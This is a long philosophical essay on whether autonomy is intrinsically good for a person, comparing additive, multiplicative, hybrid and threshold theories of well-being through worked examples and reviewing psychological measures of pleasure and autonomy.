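In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2019) argues that freedom of choice is not valuable in itself. If it were, he claims, five conditions should hold, but he shows that they can't all be true, using a theorem similar to one by Peter Jones and Robert Sugden. One condition is that a set of options gives you some valuable freedom if rational people could disagree about which option they most prefer. Another is that an extra option adds none of this value if any rational person would rank it below the others.

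Gustafsson's conclusion is most damaging to the view that merely having options is good in itself. Raz can avoid it more easily, because he requires only an adequate range of options and thinks their value lies in what a person does with them. On his view, an extra option may be worth nothing to someone who already has enough.

Wall takes from Nozick the idea that some choices are between goods that have no single correct ranking. A life as a nurse and a life as a musician might both be good without either being better or the two being equally good. Since there is no better one to find, someone who chooses between them settles what her life will be about, which an adviser who knew all the facts could not do for her. This helps explain why choosing would matter even to someone with perfect advice, but it doesn't yet show that she is better off for having made the choice herself.

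Hurka's argument has the same gap. It is about what makes a life better, not what makes it better for the person living it, so a theory of well-being needs the further premise that people benefit from realising their agency. Hurka doesn't try to supply that premise. Connie Rosati (2007) reports that he rejects talk of what is "good for" someone, comparing it to calling a false belief "true for" the person who holds it.

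Rosati defends the idea of what is good for a person. She thinks that a person's good matters because the person matters, and she connects a person's good to autonomy. In *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006), she says that because we have a capacity for autonomy, we face the task of settling which desires to pursue. We can't satisfy them all, because we want more than our money and time allow, we have only one life, and some pursuits become impossible as we get older.

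Rosati, in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes how a vow moved her to act thirty-five years after she made it. She thinks that vows and commitments can give us what she calls reasons of self-constitution, which come from making ourselves into particular people, and that these reasons concern our own good.

One could develop these ideas into an argument that autonomy is good in itself. If Hana is a being who has to settle what her life will be about, then a life in which others settle it for her lacks part of what is good for such a being. This argument explains better than Hurka's why it matters that her plans are her own, and not just that she affects the world. But a hedonist can agree that Hana is such a being, and that her commitments affect what she finds satisfying, while still holding that only the satisfaction benefits her. To rule this out, we need a separate reason to think that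 settling these things herself is good for her, and Hooker's comparison is still the most direct one.

### Is autonomy a local ideal?

Not everyone will prefer Hana's chosen life. In many families, parents have a large say in their children's careers and marriages. Someone raised in such a family might find the arranged life just as good, or better, because it keeps the family close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that individual autonomy is a basic moral value is a modern development in Western thought, and attempts to define autonomy more exactly raise doubts about whether it is good for everyone.

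A belief can arise in one particular culture and still be true, as the germ theory of disease did. But we can see germs under a microscope, whereas Hooker's argument relies on which life seems better to us. If careful people from different backgrounds disagree about Hana, our own reaction is weaker evidence. Psychologists have found that people with more autonomy tend to be happier in many cultures, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, since a hedonist would expect the same result.

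Some of the disagreement may be about independence, which is not the same as autonomy. Suppose a woman has thought about marriage, wants her parents to choose her husband, and could refuse their choice. She is far more autonomous than Hana in the arranged life, though she relies just as much on her family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many recent theorists have tried to separate autonomy from individualism in this way. People who value family authority might therefore value some autonomy too.

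Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, answers the related charge that such ideals are elitist. She defines autonomy as a disposition to think for yourself about important matters, and argues that a worthwhile life requires it. She says everyone capable of well-being has some ability to do this. Some people have more of it than others, but the same is true of the ability to be happy, and nobody thinks this makes happiness an elitist ideal. She criticises Aristotle for ranking the philosopher's life above all others and holding that nobody would freely choose manual labour. On her view, different people need different pursuits, and they must also enjoy those pursuits for their lives to go well.

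Reichlin accepts that autonomy may be worth less to people who, for cultural or personal reasons, find making decisions distressing. He thinks it still has some value for them, and that with support they can learn to appreciate it. Many people probably can. But a novice in a monastery may also find obedience hard at first and treasure it later. If learning to appreciate autonomy is evidence that it was good for us all along, the same reasoning applies to obedience, so Reichlin needs a further reason to treat the two differently.

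### What unites the list?

Hooker's list of goods includes autonomy, but Fletcher's does not. Critics such as Ben Bradley ask whether any principle decides which goods belong on such a list. If there isn't one, philosophers who add autonomy may just be listing what they admire.

Perfectionists hold that a good life develops and exercises human nature. The ability to form plans and carry them out is part of that nature, so they count autonomy as good in itself, for the same reason as knowledge and friendship. But people can also lie and hold grudges, and perfectionists have to explain why exercising those abilities does people no good. Pleasure is a difficulty too, because someone who enjoys lying in the sun is not exercising her nature very much, yet the enjoyment seems good for her.

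L. W. Sumner objects that someone could perfect all his abilities and still get little satisfaction from his life. Badhwar replies that this shows only that perfection is not enough for well-being, not that well-being doesn't require it. She is right about the logic, but her reply gives no reason to think that well-being requires perfection.

Reichlin wants to unite the list without a theory of human perfection. Many perfectionists, he points out, rely on a controversial metaphysics of human nature, defend one ideal life for everyone, or value only what is unique to humans. His proposal is that the items on the list are all desirable, and he counts a thing as desirable if it meets five conditions:

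1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome it, even if they did not want it before.
3. The satisfaction it brings is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it badly when they lose it.

Reichlin argues that people's attitudes toward autonomy are evidence that it is good, though they are not what makes it good. Most people want to make choices about their lives, and those used to following other people's plans can find a special satisfaction in acting on their own convictions. People who have always been free to travel and speak their minds may hardly think about that freedom, but they feel its loss if their democracy collapses. He also says that the loss of autonomy in old age is one of the main causes of declining well-being.

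Reichlin's conditions don't clearly separate what is good in itself from what is good only as a means. He puts health on his list because it meets all five, but the case of Giles in his coma suggests that health is good only as a means. The same goes for sleep, which also seems to meet most of the conditions. A hedonist can therefore agree that autonomy is desirable in Reichlin's sense and explain this by its effects on how we feel. Reichlin also doubts that ordinary pleasure belongs on the list, because it doesn't usually bring lasting satisfaction. Anyone who thinks that both pleasure and autonomy are good in themselves will be reluctant to exclude ordinary pleasure for the sake of a unified list.

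Other list theorists deny that they need a unifying feature. Andrew Moore holds that each good is its own good-maker. Christopher Rice argues that demanding a common feature begs the question against pluralists, who think that several kinds of thing are good in themselves for a person, with no single good underlying them. Fletcher adds that every explanation stops somewhere, and that hedonists may have nothing informative to say about why pleasure is good. If they answer that it is good because of how it feels, we can ask why that feeling is good for us. If hedonists are allowed to stop there, they can't fairly object when a pluralist says that running your own life is good for you and gives no deeper reason.

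Hedonism is still the simpler theory, because it leaves only one good unexplained, but simplicity should decide only between theories that are otherwise equally plausible. Someone who is confident that Hana is better off in the life she chose, even though it feels the same, has a reason to accept a longer list of goods.

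## Ways to combine pleasure and autonomy in one theory

Suppose Hana is better off in the life she chose than in the one her parents arranged, although she enjoys both equally. Running her own life might have added to her well-being separately from her pleasure, or it might have made her pleasures worth more because she was enjoying a life of her own. We can't tell which from Hooker's comparison, since Hana is happy in both lives. But the answer matters for people who are unhappy, and for anyone deciding how to help them.

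### Several goods or several factors

In *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard distinguishes listing what is good for people from explaining why it is good. He calls the items on the list constituents, and whatever explains their place on it factors. Pluralists believe in more than one constituent, such as pleasure and achievement, while hybrid theorists believe in more than one factor. Robert Adams, for example, holds that well-being consists in enjoying what is excellent. On a simple reading of this view, only one kind of thing is good for us, but it takes both enjoyment and excellence to make it good.

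Suppose a woman enjoys a walking holiday that she planned herself. A pluralist can count two benefits, the pleasure and the self-direction, and will add that a coach tour would have given her only the pleasure. A hybrid theorist might count one benefit, her enjoyment of a self-directed holiday, and say that its size depends on both how much she enjoyed the holiday and how far she directed it herself.

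Woodard thinks holism makes a theory hybrid, meaning that how much one factor contributes to well-being depends on the others. In the strictest version, which he calls joint necessity, a factor contributes nothing unless the others are present. In looser versions, each factor contributes something alone and more when combined with the others.

Holism undermines one argument for hedonism. Parfit noticed that some hedonists argue that knowledge would not be good for a person who neither enjoyed nor wanted it, and conclude that when someone does enjoy knowledge, only the enjoyment is good for them. This follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, which holism denies. Someone could likewise think that running your own life makes a happy life better, even if it does you no good when you get no joy from it.

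### Three lives

To compare these theories, suppose Nadia's life could go in one of three ways. In the managed life, her rich parents choose her job, home and friends, and she is delighted with all of them. In the self-directed life, she considers several careers, becomes a carpenter and has an ordinary share of worries. In the hard but free life, she turns down easier work to run a hill farm, where she makes every decision herself and is usually cold, tired and lonely.

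Let P be the amount of pleasure in a person's life minus the pain, and let A be how far she successfully exercises her autonomy, on whatever account of success we accept. For now, both run from 0 to 10.

| Life | P | A | Pleasure alone | Average of P and A | P × A/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | 9 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Self-directed | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Hard but free | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

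A hedonist looks only at pleasure and ranks the managed life first. Someone who averages or multiplies the scores for pleasure and autonomy ranks the self-directed life first and the managed life last.

### Adding separate goods

Hooker holds that the goods on his list are separable, which means that each benefits a person even when she has none of the others. The simplest way to represent this is a weighted average. If pleasure has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and autonomy has the rest, then well-being is:

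wP + (1 − w)A

The managed life then scores 9w + 2(1 − w), which is 2 + 7w, and the self-directed life scores 6w + 7(1 − w), which is 7 − w. The managed life is better when:

2 + 7w > 7 − w
8w > 5
w > 0.625

A person who puts five eighths of the weight on pleasure should be indifferent between the managed life and the self-directed one, and anyone who puts more on it should prefer the managed one. The hard but free life scores 10 − 8w, where w is the weight on pleasure, and beats the self-directed life only when w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. The self-directed life therefore comes first for weights between about 0.43 and 0.625. Two people can agree that both goods matter and on how to combine them, yet recommend different lives because they use different weights, and the formula gives no basis for choosing a weight.

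Hooker accepts that a good can benefit someone who doesn't want it. He imagines a woman who resents a relationship for years before she realises it was a blessing, and perhaps the only significant good in her life. He thinks it was benefiting her all along, although her distress counted against that benefit. If autonomy works the same way, a woman who hates making her own decisions gains some well-being from making more of them, and anyone helping her has to ask whether she gains more than the distress takes away.

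The main objection to adding is that it makes the value of each good independent of how much a person has of the other. With equal weights, one more point of autonomy is worth half a point of well-being to Nadia, whether she is blissful or wretched. Many people think that a wretched person needs relief much more than she needs more autonomy, and that autonomy does her little good until her life is bearable. Also, if we can add goods without limit, enough of them will make up for any amount of misery.

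### Requiring both

Multiplying the scores makes both goods necessary, because a zero for either gives a total of zero. It ranks Nadia's lives in the same order as averaging does, but it has different implications for how to help her. In the managed life, one more point of autonomy raises the product by 0.9, while one more point of pleasure raises it by only 0.2. On the farm, one more point of pleasure raises the product by 1, and she has no more autonomy to gain. Multiplying therefore implies that a helper should supply whichever good is scarcer, which seems sensible for lives like these.

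Raz's theory is the best-known one that requires two things at once, although these are not quite pleasure and autonomy. Raz holds that well-being depends mainly on wholehearted and successful pursuit of goals that are worth pursuing. Hooker tests this with the case of Ajay, who already has some success of that kind. Ajay then discovers a drink he can savour every night before bed, or starts having especially pleasant dreams. Hooker thinks Ajay is now a little better off, though the pleasure has nothing to do with his goals.

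Raz had already discussed passive pleasures. Someone who enjoys the sun on a beach feels a real pleasure, but Raz denies that it makes his life any better or more successful if he has no particular interest in beaches. A flower lover's pleasure in a rose is different, because it fits in with what he does and cares about. Hooker agrees that pleasures like the flower lover's may matter more. He even allows that perhaps no amount of passive pleasure is worth giving up a significant amount of some other good, but he insists that passive pleasures still count for something.

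Hooker seems right about this. If Ajay were in hospital, a nurse who brought him the drink would be doing him good, and nobody would first ask how it fitted in with his projects. Raz could reply that the drink improves Ajay's evening but not his life as a whole. That distinction is reasonable, but a helper can also care about how someone's evening goes.

Woodard describes several other ways to defend theories that require two things. A defender can simply deny that Ajay is better off, which is no more stubborn than a hedonist's denial that achievements benefit us. Shelly Kagan suggests that a bodily pleasure might always be enjoyment of something good, namely one's own body, so the drink would meet both requirements. This wouldn't cover a man who enjoys counting grains of sand. It also wouldn't help a theory that requires pleasure and autonomy. Ajay's dreams are the harder case for that theory,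 because he decides to have the drink, whereas nobody directs their own dreams.

The product can avoid this result if we apply it to whole lives instead of to each pleasure. Ajay's dreams then raise the P of a life that is largely his own, and so benefit him. But the formula gives odd results for short periods. Suppose Nadia's friends could give her a surprise weekend, with scores of 9 for pleasure and 2 for autonomy, or pay for one that she plans herself, with scores of 6 and 7. The weekend she plans has the higher product, 4.2 compared with 1.8, though most people would think the surprise was the better present.

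Chris Heathwood makes a similar objection to theories that require enjoyment of something worthwhile. If Miles Davis's music is worthier than Madonna's, such a theory could imply that we should reward a friend with a Miles Davis concert she would only mildly enjoy instead of a Madonna concert that would make her ecstatic. Woodard answers that a hybrid theory can avoid this by giving more weight to how much she enjoys the music than to how good it is.

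The political philosopher Will Kymlicka makes autonomy a condition of every benefit. He holds that a person's life goes better only if she leads it according to her own beliefs about what has value. Mathison finds this too strong. Some professional athletes play only for the money and see no value in the game, yet it still seems good for them to break a record.

Woodard's looser kind of hybrid doesn't require any one good to be present for the others to count. For example, we could score each life halfway between Nadia's average and her product. The managed life then scores 3.65, the self-directed life 5.35 and the hard but free life 4. A life with 10 for pleasure and 0 for autonomy scores 2.5, so pleasure counts without autonomy but counts for more with it. This seems closer to what most people believe than either adding or multiplying. However, we now have to defend both the weights of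 the goods and how strongly they affect each other.

### Counting only happiness that is one's own

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), L. W. Sumner objects that hedonism takes away people's authority to decide which goods to pursue. Hedonists who define pleasure as a feeling tell us that we must always prefer the life with more of it, and those who define it as any experience we like tell us not to care whether the experience is real. Both overrule a person who would choose a bitter truth over a comfortable delusion.

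In a 1996 book, Sumner argues that well-being is authentic happiness, by which he means happiness with one's life that is informed and autonomous. To be happy with your life, you must judge that it is going well and feel good. As Mathison explains, how much the information matters is up to you. If the deceived businessman would be devastated to learn the truth, his happiness counts for less, but if he wouldn't mind, it counts in full.

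The autonomy requirement isn't optional in this way. A woman whose teachers have indoctrinated her since childhood to believe that worship is the only source of real happiness can't waive the requirement by saying she doesn't mind the indoctrination, because that opinion may also come from her teachers. Sumner treats autonomy as what makes a person's verdict on her life her own, rather than as a further good to add to her happiness.

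According to Mathison, Sumner's preferred answer is that a person's well-being is undefined when her verdict on her life isn't her own. If Nadia's parents have shaped her values so thoroughly that her contentment isn't hers, the managed life has no score, rather than a 9 or a 1.8. Mathison objects that Sumner himself requires a theory of well-being to give an answer in every situation. The gap also matters in practice, because we want to be able to say that a contented cult member is better off than a tormented one. Sumner could say that only the part of a member's life that the cult has shaped lacks a score, so curing her toothache would still benefit her, but some cults shape nearly everything in their members' lives.

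Sumner's theory also fits badly with the experience requirement, which he defends in the 1992 article as the lasting insight of hedonism. If the businessman's happiness counts for less because of a lie he never discovers, the lie harms him without affecting his experience. Sumner could instead make the weaker claim that every benefit must include some experience, while allowing facts outside experience to affect how large the benefit is.

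### Discounting pleasure for lack of freedom

Others avoid undefined scores by reducing the value of happiness that isn't autonomous. Fred Feldman suggests such a discount, and Mathison illustrates it with a person whose happiness counts for +5 instead of +10. In *Educating for well-being and autonomy*, Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers favour a "freedom-sensitive attitudinal hedonism". Like Feldman, they treat pleasure as an attitude. They use the theory to explain why schools should help children become autonomous, although they rank this aim below the children's well-being. They argue that the two are linked by the freedom people need to be morally responsible.

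Neither proposal specifies how large the discount should be. Suppose pleasure loses half its value in a life with no autonomy, and proportionately less as autonomy rises. The managed life then scores 9 × 0.6, or 5.4, and the self-directed life scores 6 × 0.85, or 5.1. The self-directed life scores higher only if pleasure in a life with no autonomy loses more than about 56 per cent of its value. Multiplying P by A/10 is the extreme case, in which such pleasure loses all its value.

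Discounting less autonomous pleasures keeps one attractive feature of hedonism, that nothing benefits a person who feels no pleasure. Autonomy makes pleasures better but isn't a separate good, so the view can't explain how self-direction could benefit someone whose life contains no pleasure, however much she achieves by her own efforts.

### Why multiplying fails for suffering

So far P has never been negative. Suppose Nadia now has more pain than pleasure, so that P is −6. If A is 8, the product is −4.8. If A is only 2, the product is −1.2. By this measure, taking away most of her control over her life makes her much better off, even though she suffers exactly as much as before.

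Mathison raises the same problem for Sumner and Feldman with the case of George, an optimist who loved life until he joined a cult. Its leader has taught him that life is nasty and brutish and that the world is about to end, and George grows more miserable every day. If a lack of autonomy reduces the value of happiness from +10 to +5, it should also reduce the badness of George's unhappiness from −10 to −5. But surely the indoctrination hasn't made his unhappiness less bad for him. Mathison thinks that, if anything, George is worse off than he believes.

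We could reverse the adjustment for unhappy people, so that a lack of autonomy always makes things worse. Mathison answers with an imaginary Prince Harry, whose palace upbringing gave him such expensive tastes that a lavish dinner at a friend's house convinces him his life is going terribly. Harry didn't choose his standards any more than George did, but it would be strange to conclude that he is even worse off than he thinks. Mathison believes Harry is better off than he thinks. A hedonist might say that Harry's misery is as bad as it feels, even if its cause is silly.

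The better solution is to drop the autonomy requirement for unhappiness, so that George is as badly off as he feels. Mathison concludes that anyone who wants to avoid an objective standard should do this. In the example, we would multiply P by A/10 when P is positive and use P alone when it is negative. This removes the absurd result, but it is hard for Sumner to accept. He requires autonomy because an assessment of someone's life should be her own, and that reason applies to negative assessments as much as to positive ones.

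The looser hybrid has the same fault in a milder form. It scores a life halfway between the average and the product, so the life with a P of −6 scores −1.6 when A is 2 and −1.9 when A is 8. More autonomy still makes that life slightly worse. Simple averaging avoids this fault, because more autonomy raises the score from −2 to 1. But it implies that a life with much more pain than pleasure is good overall if the person has enough autonomy.

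### A floor of feeling

One way to avoid that conclusion is to give feeling priority when it is bad enough. Hawkins proposes such a theory, though she combines feeling with informed preference (what a person would prefer if she knew the relevant facts) rather than with autonomy itself. As Woodard describes it, we first rank the lives open to a person by how she would feel in them. We then find the point below which her mood is so low that it distorts her judgement, as when a depressed woman thinks that everything in her life is worthless. Her mood takes priority below that point, and her informed preferences take priority above it.

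Suppose the line for Nadia is at 3 on the scale of pleasure. The farm life, at 2, falls below it, so both other lives are better for her, even though she has complete control on the farm. The managed and self-directed lives are above the line, so which of them is better for her depends on which she would prefer if she knew what each was like. If she would prefer to have her parents run everything, the managed life is better. On this theory, she therefore has authority over her own good without having to value autonomy.

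In *The subjective intuition*, Hawkins (2010) explains why feeling has this role. She argues that theories based on a person's own mental states go wrong if they aim only to honour that person's point of view, and that they need to restore some features of traditional hedonism. But feeling need not mean pleasure. In the later *Faring Well*, she says that pleasure can be good but is hardly the most important positive part of our experience.

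The line is hard to place because misery doesn't always distort judgement. A grieving widow may see very clearly what matters to her, and so may the protester who goes to prison for democratic reform. If the line is where distortion begins, it will differ from person to person, and a helper has to find it before knowing whether to follow someone's preferences or try to lift her mood. The line also means that a tiny change in mood can reverse the ranking of two lives. If slightly more pleasure raised the farm above the line, it could go from the worst of Nadia's three lives to the best, as long as she had preferred it all along.

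### Letting either be enough

Theories that require two things at once have trouble with Ajay's case because one thing sometimes seems to be enough. Steven Wall and David Sobel accept this. They think that some objective goods benefit people who don't care about them, and that getting what you like can benefit you even if there is nothing especially good about it. A child can gain from learning the violin without ever enjoying it. And if you prefer one whisky to another, the one you prefer is better for you, even though neither is objectively better.

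Wall and Sobel argue that a desire for something can make it good for a person, just as liking a taste or sensation can, at least when the person knows what the thing is like and it doesn't conflict with any objective value. Many theorists would accept this only for tastes and sensations, but Wall and Sobel ask why a liking for a sensation should be able to create a benefit when a desire for something else cannot. They also think that people's preferences can settle what is best for them when several good options are equal or can't be ranked. In the choice between nursing and music, for example, a preference for music can make that life the better one.

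Richard Kraut's "icicle fanatic" is a hard case for Wall and Sobel. This man spends his winters knocking down as many icicles as he can before they melt, with a hired crew and a fleet of trucks. Woodard adds that he gets no pleasure from it. Kraut thinks the man gains nothing by satisfying this desire. Wall and Sobel would probably say he gains something, since they think that if a man is doing a pointless task anyway, a friend who wanted the best for him would care whether he wanted to be doing it. That is plausible if wanting to do the task makes it less tedious, but if it makes no difference to how he feels, it is much less clear why a friend should care.

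Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, defends a similar view, on which a thing is good for a person if she cares about it enough and in the right way, or if it has the right kind of value independently of her attitudes, or both. If autonomy has that kind of value, the woman who would gladly let her sister make all her decisions gains by getting what she wants and loses by giving up running her own life. The theory describes her situation well, but we can't tell from it whether she gains more than she loses.

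Both theories are presented as hybrids because they explain benefits in two ways. By Woodard's definition, a theory is hybrid only if the factors affect each other's contribution. Wall and Sobel's theory meets this definition more easily, because objective values can limit which desires count. They also hold that a life is good overall only if it is acceptable in both respects. On their view, great suffering can ruin a life full of achievement, and a completely pointless life is not good for someone however much she enjoys it. They admit that their idea of a good life is somewhat vague. In Nadia's case, they would need to say how low pleasure can fall before the farm stops being acceptable, which is much like finding Hawkins's line.

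### Agency as part of welfare

The AI researcher Richard Ngo also includes both goods in his definition of welfare, which consists partly of hedonic experience, especially of a human-like kind, and partly of high agency directed towards human-like goals. By agency he means the ability to achieve one's own goals. The definition implies that stimulating the pleasure centres of someone's brain all day would not give her the best possible life. Because the goals must be human-like, it also doesn't count the agency of an imagined machine that wants only to make paperclips and is extremely good at it. Ngo doesn't find a universe full of such machines valuable just because they get what they want, though he finds it more appealing if they are also happy.

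Ngo's definition comes from a discussion of different ways to be altruistic. One is to care about someone's welfare, which suits infants, animals and others who can't make decisions for themselves. Another is to care about their agency, which suits people whose abilities are close to your own. Ngo warns against caring only about whether future people achieve their goals, because we could satisfy that concern by creating people who only want grass to be green. A reader replied that the same problem arises for happiness, since we could create people who are made ecstatic by green grass. The reader also objected that if Ngo avoids this by including agency in welfare, he blurs the distinction he set out to draw between caring about welfare and caring about agency.

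The objection shows a real risk of counting autonomy twice. Suppose a helper measures Nadia's welfare by the average of P and A, then adds half of A because she also cares about Nadia's agency. The managed life now scores 6.5, the self-directed life 10 and the farm 11. The farm moves into first place only because autonomy is counted once as part of Nadia's welfare and again as something to respect.

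Ngo could answer by separating two kinds of agency, in line with Sen's distinction between well-being and agency. Running her own life may be part of what is good for Nadia, while her campaign to save a distant forest is a goal that others might support for her sake without making her better off. A helper can then care about both without counting either twice. But the helper has to decide which of Nadia's goals belong to her welfare, and can't do that from the phrase "human-like goals" alone.

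### Lopsided lives

Any theory with more than one good has to assess lives that have a great deal of one good and little or none of another. Life on the experience machine, for example, has plenty of pleasure and very little else. *Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017) considers the opposite case, a life with great pain, no pleasure, and vast amounts of other goods such as knowledge, friendship and freedom. Pummer finds it plausible that there is a limit to how good a life with enough pain and no pleasure can be, however much of the other goods it contains. Hedonists can easily accept this limit, but pluralists who simply add up goods cannot, because a large enough amount of knowledge and freedom would outweigh any finite amount of pain.

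A pluralist might set a threshold of pain and say that other goods, such as knowledge and friendship, can make a life as good as you like below it but not at or above it. Pummer asks us to imagine two lives that differ only by a tiny amount of pain, one just below the threshold and the other exactly at it. If we give both the same enormous amount of these other goods, the first becomes vastly better than the second. It is hard to believe that so little pain could make so great a difference. Saying that the threshold is vague doesn't help much, because on a standard theory of vagueness some pair of neighbouring lives still differs in this way, even if it is indeterminate which pair.

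Diminishing returns look more promising. Hooker already believes that the more you have of a good, the less you gain from adding to it. We can represent this by adding the square roots of Nadia's scores. The managed life then scores about 4.4, the self-directed life 5.1 and the farm 4.6. This method favours balance without making either good necessary. A life with 5 for both goods scores about 4.5, while one with 10 for pleasure and 0 for autonomy scores about 3.2, though the original scores add up to 10 in both lives.

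But diminishing returns don't set a limit on their own, because square roots keep growing, however slowly. If a life contained 1,000 units of pain, each counting in full, a little over a million units of other goods would still make it good overall. The limit Pummer has in mind requires the total contribution of these goods to stay below some ceiling.

Pummer uses four lives with equal pleasure and no pain to illustrate a drawback of limiting how much other goods can add to a life's score. He supposes that the limit is 1,000.

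| Units of other goods | What they add to well-being |
|---|---|
| 5 | 300 |
| 200 | 999 |
| 500 | 999.99 |
| 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

Going from 5 units to 200 adds 699 points, while going from 500 to 20 million adds less than a hundredth of a point. Pummer finds it implausible that the much larger increase could matter so much less. He thinks these problems push us back towards simple theories, especially hedonism, although he doesn't claim to have shown that hedonism is the most plausible theory.

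The ceiling seems less objectionable than Pummer suggests. It isn't absurd that a person who already has more friends and knowledge than anyone in history would gain almost nothing from millions more of each. A hedonist has to say that all these goods add nothing even to the first life.

Autonomy may also have an upper limit. If it means governing your own life, you can't be more than fully in charge at any moment. It would have no such limit if it grew with every new option, as Hurka's argument seems to imply, but it can have one if, as Raz holds, it requires only an adequate range of options. Suppose autonomy can add at most 10 points to an hour and severe pain takes away 15. Then every hour of severe pain is bad for Nadia however free she is, and a longer life of such hours is worse for her than a shorter one.

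This doesn't cover every lopsided life, because the pain might come all at once. Suppose Nadia spends a year in agony and then lives for thousands of years without pleasure or pain, freely carrying out her own plans. If we add up the hours, the free years eventually outweigh the agony. A pluralist could accept that, or could limit what autonomy adds to a whole life as well as to each hour. On a view that counts autonomy only when it comes with pleasure, those thousands of years add nothing.

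## Measuring the two goods and weighing one against the other

Nadia is imaginary, so we could choose her scores for pleasure and autonomy. A helper comparing two lives for a real person has to find out how much pleasure and autonomy each one contains, then decide how much of one good makes up for a loss of the other. Psychologists have developed many scales relevant to the first task, and economists have begun to study the second by asking people what they would choose.

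### Measuring how people feel

One way to measure pleasure is to contact people several times during the day and ask how they feel right then. This method, called experience sampling, is expensive, so most surveys ask people to look back instead. British government statisticians, for instance, ask "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" In *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) used a longer scale, on which people rate from 1 to 7 how much they typically feel each of twelve emotions, such as "pleased" and "worried/anxious". The researchers reversed the scores for unpleasant emotions and averaged all twelve.

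Answers like these depend on memory, which can differ from what people reported at the time. Hersch's *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* cites a 1996 study of colonoscopy patients that found such a difference. If a patient remembers less pain than she reported during the procedure, a hedonist should generally trust the earlier reports. Experience sampling reduces this problem, but it doesn't show whether one person's 7 feels the same as another's.

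Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life, not a feeling. *Life satisfaction and sustainability* gives the standard question, which people answer from 0 to 10: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Longer scales include statements such as "If I could live my life over, I would change many things". The deceived businessman might have answered 10 to the standard question. A monk who whips himself might be completely satisfied with a painful life, and someone who expects very little might be satisfied with a life that is going badly by most other standards.

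### Measuring how far people run their own lives

*Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being* (Martela and Sheldon, 2019) defines autonomy in self-determination theory as a sense of volition and of owning one's behaviour. Researchers in this tradition use questionnaires to ask people how far they feel a sense of choice and freedom in what they do, or how far they feel forced to do things they wouldn't choose.

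Carol Ryff's Psychological Well-Being Scale covers six elements, including autonomy. Her autonomy items are mostly about independence of mind, such as whether you trust your own opinions when most people disagree. Another element, environmental mastery, covers control over one's circumstances, with items such as "I feel I am in charge of the situation in which I live".

The two kinds of autonomy score can differ widely for the same person. A woman who wants her parents to choose her husband may feel entirely free in following their advice, and so score high on a need scale but low on Ryff's. Leila, the political prisoner, might score high on Ryff's scale because she holds firmly to unpopular opinions, though she can decide almost nothing about her life.

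| What researchers measure | Sample question or item | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | How happy did you feel yesterday? | Feelings people have forgotten, and anything outside experience |
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with life as a whole? | Day-to-day misery, low expectations and deception |
| Felt autonomy | Do you feel a sense of choice in what you do? | Manipulation, and a lack of real options |
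| Ryff's autonomy | Do you trust your own opinions when others disagree? | Whether you can act on those opinions |

A more basic limitation of all these autonomy items is that they measure only how autonomous people feel, which can differ from how autonomous they are. Owen's father secretly steered him into the law, but Owen would say that his career reflects what he really wants. Other people have good options and feel trapped, perhaps because they are depressed. The difference may not matter much to a psychologist who wants to know what makes people happy, since the feeling of control may be enough. But it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks autonomy is good in itself, because these items can't show what Ruth has and Edna lacks.

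A better measure would also include facts about the person's situation, such as which jobs she could get, who controls her money and what would happen if she refused. Margolis and colleagues suggest that people who know someone well could judge some objective goods, such as whether she has fulfilled her creative potential. Researchers could try the same for autonomy, but the person who knows most about Owen's choice of career is his father, who manipulated him.

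### How closely the measures agree

If people who have one good nearly always have the others, it may not matter much which one we measure. Margolis and colleagues tested this in three online studies with 1,213 participants in all, mostly from Britain or the United States. Besides pleasure and life satisfaction, they measured desire fulfilment by asking people to list the six things they most wanted in life and rate how far they had each one. They measured eudaimonia, or flourishing as a person, with statements such as "I have realized my creative, artistic, intellectual, or athletic potential". Their "Rich and Sexy" scale covered wealth, beauty, sex and social status.

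Random errors in answering make correlations look weaker than they are. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If scales with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have an observed correlation of 0.60, the corrected figure is 0.60 / √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.71. The combined results of the studies, after this correction, were as follows.

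| Measure | Correlation with pleasure | Correlation with life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.79 | – |
| Desire fulfilment | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Eudaimonia | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Rich and Sexy | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Ryff's scale (total) | 0.76 | 0.85 |

These are strong correlations, but they allow many exceptions. If pleasure and eudaimonia both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.62, about 29 per cent of people are above average on one and below average on the other. The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusions. Open-mindedness correlated at 0.45 with eudaimonia but only 0.12 with pleasure, so a school that made its pupils more open-minded might seem to benefit them if a study measured eudaimonia but not if it measured pleasure.

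Some of the agreement may come from the way people fill in questionnaires, since those who tended to describe themselves in flattering terms scored higher on every measure. Ryff's scale also includes statements about being pleased with one's life or feeling worn down by it, which raise its correlation with happiness. Because autonomy is only one of the scale's six elements, we can infer little from the figure of 0.76 about how closely autonomy and pleasure are related.

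Even a perfect correlation between autonomy and happiness would fit both hedonism and pluralism, because something can be good in itself and also make people happy.

### Part of well-being or a cause of it?

Ryff counts autonomy as part of well-being, but many other psychologists measure only subjective well-being, which consists of life satisfaction, frequent pleasant feelings and few unpleasant ones. Martela and Sheldon found that researchers who measure more than subjective well-being have used at least 45 methods and 63 elements, from volunteering to clear thinking.

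Martela and Sheldon split well-being into three categories: motives and activities, such as helping others; the satisfaction of psychological needs, including autonomy; and subjective well-being. Activities help to satisfy needs, and satisfied needs improve subjective well-being. Autonomy is therefore both a part of well-being in the broad sense and a cause of subjective well-being. Martela and Sheldon recommend measuring need satisfaction and subjective well-being side by side.

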